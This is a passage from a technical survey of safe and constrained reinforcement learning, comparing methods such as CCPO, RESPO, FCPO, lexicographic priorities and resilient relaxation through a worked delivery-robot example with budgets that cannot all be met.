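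Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough fixed step, every such combined update improves task performance and reduces the merged risk. Under an additional assumption about the risk's gradient, they also bound the number of updates needed to bring the risk close to its minimum. But the guarantee covers only the merged risk, so an update may make one rule's violations worse if it reduces another's enough. CCPO resolves conflicts between the task and safety, but it handles conflicts between rules only through the merging formula.

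In an emergency-braking task, CCPO kept the vehicle safe from every state tested and performed on average 1.05 per cent below the optimum. It also had few violations in four other control tasks.

### Guarantees in random environments

Random movement can make persistent safety impossible. In Chow and colleagues' grid, 5 per cent of moves go to a random neighbouring cell. Any move from a cell beside an obstacle could therefore hit it, so the elimination procedure removes that cell, then its neighbours, and eventually every cell except the goal. With even one obstacle, no policy can guarantee that the agent will never hit it, although a careful policy may make a collision very unlikely.

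Most of the methods therefore have their strongest proven results in deterministic environments. The table lists each method's assumptions, and "none" means the agent can learn from experience without a model.

| Method | Model of the environment | Do its safety guarantees cover random environments? | Treatment of several rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAC | approximate model known in advance | no | one barrier function per rule |
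| NLBAC | learned | no | one barrier function per rule, or one learned barrier for all |
| RESPO | none | partly | separate cost and probability per rule |
| Multiplier network | none | no | one merged function |
| CCPO | none | no | one merged risk signal |

With given barriers, BLAC and NLBAC can guarantee safety only if the policy satisfies the inequalities in the real environment, which training doesn't ensure. RESPO is proven to converge in random environments with finitely many states and actions, but only to a locally optimal policy. Ganai and colleagues prove that the agent returns to a persistently safe state whenever it can, but only for deterministic environments and a discount factor close enough to 1.

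RESPO can also become very cautious when some risk is unavoidable. The delivery robot has at least a 10 per cent chance of a collision in each corridor, so even with two detours its chance of at least one collision is 19 per cent. At the start, p is therefore 0.19, and the objective still gives the task a weight of 0.81. But the expected safety cost is always positive, so the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches its cap. If the cap is above about 13 minutes per collision, the robot ends up taking both detours, which take 7 minutes instead of 2. If the detours were slower, the cap would have to be higher for the robot to take both.

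## What can be done when the budgets cannot all be met?

An agent may exceed a budget because its current policy is poor, even though another policy would meet every budget. In that case, it needs more or better training. It may also exceed a budget because no policy can meet all the budgets. Someone then has to decide which budget to exceed and by how much, or whether to run the agent at all.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction for constraints that must hold at every step. They call a state infeasible if no policy can satisfy the constraints from there, and a policy infeasible in a state if that policy fails to satisfy them from there. They attribute such failures to imperfect training or badly designed constraints. In their emergency-braking example, a policy violated its constraint after 50 training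 steps but satisfied it after 10,000.

### Telling a poor policy from impossible budgets

If the environment is known, a linear program determines whether any policy can meet all the budgets, and if none can, the program's weights provide a proof. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) reports such a test on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The constraint required an expected total of at least 8, but the linear program showed that no policy could achieve more than 5.56.

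The training curve can look the same whether or not the budgets can all be met, so it is not a reliable test when there is no model. Suppose the delivery robot corrects whichever cost is further over budget, with each cost measured in its original units. With large enough steps, it can again alternate forever between averages of q = 1.6 and q = 0.9 direct passages.

| q | Collisions | Energy | Excess with budgets of 0.65 and 4 | Excess with budgets of 0.4 and 4 |
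|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.68 | 2.8 | 0.03 collisions | 0.28 collisions |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 4.2 | 0.2 energy | 0.07 collisions, 0.2 energy |

The robot runs the same two policies under both pairs of budgets, so its cost curves are identical. Both policies are over budget in each case, but only the pair of 0.4 and 4 is impossible to meet.

The recorded costs can sometimes prove that all the budgets can be met. If the robot tosses a coin before each run to choose between its two policies, it averages 0.575 collisions and 3.5 units of energy, which meets budgets of 0.65 and 4. In general, if some weighted average of the recorded costs meets every budget, so does a mixture of the policies with the same weights. If no weighted average does, it may still be possible to meet the budgets, because the algorithm may never have tried the right policies.

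In Chow and colleagues' 2019 navigation task, every method ended over the limit, and it was unclear whether any policy could meet it. More training might have reduced the critics' errors, but it wouldn't have helped if the limit was impossible.

A better test is to ignore the task and train the agent only to lower its largest ratio of cost to budget, as in the search for a joint baseline. If that ratio stays above 1 in several runs with different settings, it is more likely that the budgets can't all be met, but this isn't proof.

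### Recovery updates

When a policy goes over budget although a better one exists, a recovery step like CPO's can bring it back. In the 2019 preprint, Chow and colleagues call theirs a safeguard update:

θ ← θ − α ∇D(θ),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the step size and ∇D is the gradient of the expected safety cost. Chow and colleagues note that if α is much larger than the usual step size, the policy recovers quickly but may become too cautious.

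For several constraints, they suggest reducing the one with the worst violation. They give this extension in a single sentence and didn't test it.

With opposed costs, this rule can make the policy swing back and forth. Raising either of the robot's probabilities of going direct increases collisions at a rate of 0.3 and reduces energy use at a rate of 2. With α = 0.05, a step to reduce collisions lowers q by 0.03, but a step to reduce energy use raises it by 0.2. If the budgets are 0.65 for collisions and 4 for energy, and the robot starts at q = 0.9, one energy step takes it to 1.1, which meets both. If the collision budget is 0.4 instead, the robot ends up swinging between about 0.93 and 1.15 and never returns to optimizing the task. Since each step changes both probabilities equally, its travel time depends largely on where it started. At q = 1, it could take from 3 to 6 minutes.

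Smaller steps shrink the swings and keep the robot close to the policy at which the two excesses are equal. The units of measurement determine which policy that is.

| How the excess is measured | q | Collisions over budget | Energy over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| collisions per run, units of energy per run | 0.96 | 22% | 2% |
| collisions per hundred runs, units of energy per run | 0.69 | 2% | 16% |
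| share of each budget | 0.8 | 10% | 10% |

Dividing each excess by its budget removes the dependence on units. But it also treats a 10 per cent excess of collisions and a 10 per cent excess of energy as equally bad, and the operator may not agree.

### A penalty inside a trust region

Recovery updates switch between the task and safety. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this switch by including both in every update. Their method, FCPO, predicts the costs of nearby policies and solves

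minimise (predicted task cost) + σ Σ max{ 0, predicted Dᵢ(π) − dᵢ₀ },

subject to a trust region. The current policy is always inside this region, so the problem has a solution even if no nearby policy meets the budgets.

If the budgets can all be met and σ is at least as large as the largest correct multiplier, the penalty is exact, meaning that the penalised problem has the same optimal solution as the constrained one. For the robot with budgets of 0.65 and 4, any σ above 3.33 minutes per unit of excess gives the best policy. The designer can therefore choose a large σ without finding the exact multiplier.

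Sun and colleagues prove that, for a large enough σ, the total overspend never rises from one policy to the next, wherever training starts. Once a policy meets its budgets, later ones keep meeting them while improving at the task. The proof covers a version that adds a worst-case error to every prediction. In practice that would make the updates very small, so the algorithm relies on the trust region instead. The guarantee covers only the total overspend, so one cost may rise if another falls by more.

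They tested FCPO on eight simulated tasks. A point-shaped robot and a car each had to circle and to reach goals, and four other robots each had to move within a speed limit. They reported one safety cost for each task, with a limit of 25. FCPO's average cost was below the limit in six tasks, compared with four for CPO and three each for FOCOPS and CPPOPID. It exceeded the limit in both goal tasks, averaging 29.80 for the point-shaped robot and 31.36 for the car. It earned more reward than the other three methods in all eight tasks.

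In the car's goal task, CPPOPID's cost averaged 24.62, with about half of FCPO's reward. This suggests that the limit can be met, but the standard deviation of 36.5 makes the evidence weak. In the point's goal task, every method exceeded the limit. When Sun and colleagues raised σ from 5 to 40 in that task, FCPO's cost fell only from 30.9 to 27.3. These results can't show whether the limit is impossible to meet or the training was inadequate.

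The experiments also don't show how one σ would work for opposed costs. With the impossible budgets of 0.4 and 4, an exact solution with any σ above 3.33 meets the energy budget and exceeds the collision budget. If the designer measures energy in tens of units and σ is above 40, the reverse happens.

### Three ways to exceed impossible budgets

If the budgets are 0.4 collisions and 4 units of energy, the robot has to exceed at least one. The table compares three choices, using the fastest policy for each.

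| Choice | q | Expected collisions | Energy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep the collision budget | 0.67 | 0.4 | 4.67 (17% over) | 4.33 |
| equal relative overspend | 0.8 | 0.44 (10% over) | 4.4 (10% over) | 3.8 |
| keep the energy budget | 1 | 0.5 (25% over) | 4 | 3 |

Between q = 0.67 and q = 1, the robot can reduce one excess only by increasing the other. Over a thousand runs, meeting the energy budget instead of the collision budget saves 667 units of energy but causes 100 more collisions.

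Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the costs represent. If the robot works in a hospital and might hit patients, and the energy budget only limits the electricity bill, the operator should meet the collision budget. If the collisions are light bumps against cardboard boxes and energy is scarce, meeting the energy budget may be better. The CMDP is the same in both situations, so an algorithm can't make this judgement from its costs and budgets. Exceeding both budgets by the same proportion isn't neutral either, and would be a poor choice if the operator had set one budget cautiously and the other at the edge of what is acceptable.

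The robot can also do less of the task. Refusing a delivery causes no collisions and uses no energy, so a robot that may refuse some deliveries can meet both budgets on average. The policy with q = 0.8 exceeds each budget by 10 per cent, so refusing one delivery in 11 brings the averages down to exactly 0.4 and 4. Refusing a smaller share isn't enough, because without refusals every policy exceeds at least one budget by 10 per cent or more. Chow and colleagues saw a similar response in their office tests, where the robot sometimes stayed put when it couldn't find a clear path. The operator then has to decide how bad a missed delivery is.

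### Strict priorities

One way to specify the choice in advance is to rank the harms. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that compare policies on several criteria using a fixed order. *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) associates their work with the idea of a minimum acceptable value for a criterion. For a safety cost, the equivalent is a maximum, or budget. A planner can then proceed in three steps:

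1. Minimise the overspend on the most important cost.
2. Among the policies that achieve this minimum, minimise the overspend on the next cost, and continue down the ranking.
3. Among the policies that remain, choose the one with the lowest task cost.

In a known environment, each minimisation is a linear program. If the budgets can all be met together, every overspend is zero and the last step is the original constrained problem. Otherwise, the ranking determines which budget is exceeded. The robot chooses q = 0.67 if collisions are ranked first and q = 1 if energy is ranked first.

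The budgets matter here because the planner can stop reducing a cost once that cost is within its budget. If it minimised collisions first without a budget, it would take two detours, use 6 units of energy and have no freedom left to improve anything else. Even with budgets, a strict ranking rules out a compromise such as q = 0.8, because the planner would use any amount of extra energy to avoid the slightest excess of collisions.

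When objectives are ranked and have thresholds, learning a policy is harder than planning one. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier learning methods as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them. They add that these methods may fail to reach the goal.

If the robot applies the threshold separately at each state, it can exceed a budget that it could have met. Suppose avoiding collisions is its top priority, with a budget of 0.4 expected collisions. In corridor 2, going direct adds 0.4, which is within the threshold, so the robot does so to save energy. In corridor 1, even a detour then brings the total to 0.5. This exceeds the robot's most important budget by 25 per cent, although two detours would have caused only 0.2 expected collisions.

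*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for strictly ordered rewards, where the agent maximises one reward before considering the next. The algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy. The paper also applies them to safety constraints and compares them with other constrained methods.

### A separate price for each overspend

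Instead of ranking the harms, the designer can put a price on exceeding each budget. A slack variable eᵢ ≥ 0 measures the overspend on cost i, and the planner solves

minimise C(π) + Σ κᵢ eᵢ subject to Dᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ₀ + eᵢ for every i.

The penalty weights κᵢ stay fixed during training, unlike the multipliers in a multiplier method. FCPO's penalty is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

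Suppose the robot's operator sets a penalty of 10 minutes for each unit of excess energy. Between q = 0.67 and q = 1, going direct more often in corridor 1 saves 4 minutes of time and reduces the energy penalty by 20 minutes for each unit increase in q, but adds 0.3 excess collisions. The savings equal the added collision penalty when each excess collision is penalized by 80 minutes. The robot chooses q = 1 if the collision penalty is lower than that and q = 0.67 if it is higher. A small change in a penalty can therefore switch which budget the robot exceeds, and the robot can choose a q between these values only when the collision penalty is exactly 80 minutes.

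Squared penalties for exceeding the budgets make compromises possible, because each further unit of excess adds more to the penalty than the last. Some backup controllers already use squared penalties when limits on a single action conflict.

### Resilient constrained reinforcement learning

Ding and colleagues let the agent choose how far to relax each budget while it learns its policy. The approach comes from supervised learning, where Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, tested it on image classification and on learning from data spread across several devices. In terms of costs, the problem is

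minimise C(π) + h(r) subject to Dᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ₀ + rᵢ for every i,

where rᵢ is the increase in budget i, and h is a convex relaxation cost that the designer chooses. Let C*(r) be the lowest task cost that any policy achieves under the relaxed budgets. If C* is smooth, the solution satisfies

∂h/∂rᵢ = −∂C*/∂rᵢ for every i.

The left side is the marginal cost of relaxing budget i, and the right side is the resulting saving in task cost, which is also the budget's multiplier. Ding and colleagues call this balance a resilient equilibrium. As a budget rises, further relaxation costs more and saves less. They prove that an equilibrium exists, and that there is only one if h is strictly convex. (Their formal definition calls h concave, which is a slip.)

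For the robot with budgets of 0.4 and 4, let

h(r) = α [ (r₁/0.4)² + (r₂/4)² ],

where r₁ is the extra collisions and r₂ the extra energy. The table shows the best policy for several values of α.

| α | Collisions over budget | Energy over budget | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0% | 3 |
| 20 | 16.9% | 5.4% | 3.43 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.3% | 3.82 |
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 11.4% | 3.91 |

At α = 20, raising q by 0.01 would add 0.051 minutes to the relaxation penalty for collisions. It would also cut travel time by 0.040 minutes and the relaxation penalty for energy by 0.011 minutes, so the robot gains nothing by changing its policy. A higher α reduces the influence of travel time, but at least one budget would still be exceeded, because no policy can meet all the original budgets.

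Ding and colleagues give two algorithms that update the policy, the relaxations and the multipliers together. For the simpler one, they prove that the average loss and average violation over T updates shrink in proportion to 1/√T. The second adds a prediction step, and under stricter assumptions its final policy also converges. Both guarantees measure violations against the relaxed budgets, so only the relaxed budgets have to be strictly feasible.

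Both algorithms were tested in three small environments, each time starting from requirements that could not be met. In the randomly generated environment, a higher relaxation cost led to less relaxation, as intended. The simpler algorithm oscillated when this cost was low, but the other converged at all three cost levels.

The next environment was Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' problem with three places to monitor. The requirements amounted to the agent spending 70 per cent of its discounted time at place 1 and 75 per cent at place 2, which is impossible because the shares total 145 per cent. Both algorithms relaxed the two requirements by different amounts.

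In the last experiment, a robot on a 10-by-10 grid had to monitor three areas. Two of them had the same requirements, and the robot earned a reward for time in the third. Without relaxation, it never monitored the third area. With relaxation, it divided its time among all three and earned more reward. These experiments support the theory in environments with finitely many states, but Ding and colleagues left neural networks and learning from samples to future work.

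*Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), a later application outside reinforcement learning, describes a way to loosen target losses that are too strict for any model to meet.

### Does automatic relaxation weaken a safety limit?

The resilient method can also relax budgets that the agent could have met, accepting more harm for better task performance. Separate budgets are supposed to prevent this exchange. The robot, for example, can meet its budgets of 0.65 and 4. But a squared penalty on relaxation has a slope of zero at the original budget, so the first small increase adds almost no penalty. With each excess divided by its budget and α = 20, the method raises the robot's collision limit from 0.65 to 0.685 to save about seven seconds. If the operator's time became twice as valuable, the limit would rise to 0.72.

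In their feasibility theory, Yang and colleagues allow designers to replace a real constraint with one that is easier to solve, provided the replacement is at least as strict as the real constraint at the current step. Relaxing a real collision limit would break this rule.

When the budgets cannot all be met, an agent that runs with its task unchanged will exceed at least one of them. An explicit penalty for relaxing the budgets lets the operator choose the compromise, which might otherwise depend on step sizes and units. The designer can also keep budgets from being relaxed when they can all be met, by allowing only increases and applying a fixed penalty to every unit of increase. In the example above, any penalty over 3.33 minutes per collision keeps the collision budget at 0.65. Some budgets can be excluded from relaxation. If the collision budget is fixed at 0.4, only the energy budget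 can be relaxed, and the robot takes 4.33 minutes.

The case for relaxing a budget is weaker when nobody knows whether the budgets can all be met. A poorly trained agent may relax a budget that a better policy would have met, and its costs will then appear to be within budget. The operator therefore needs to compare the final policy with the original budgets and approve any increase before the agent runs outside a simulator.
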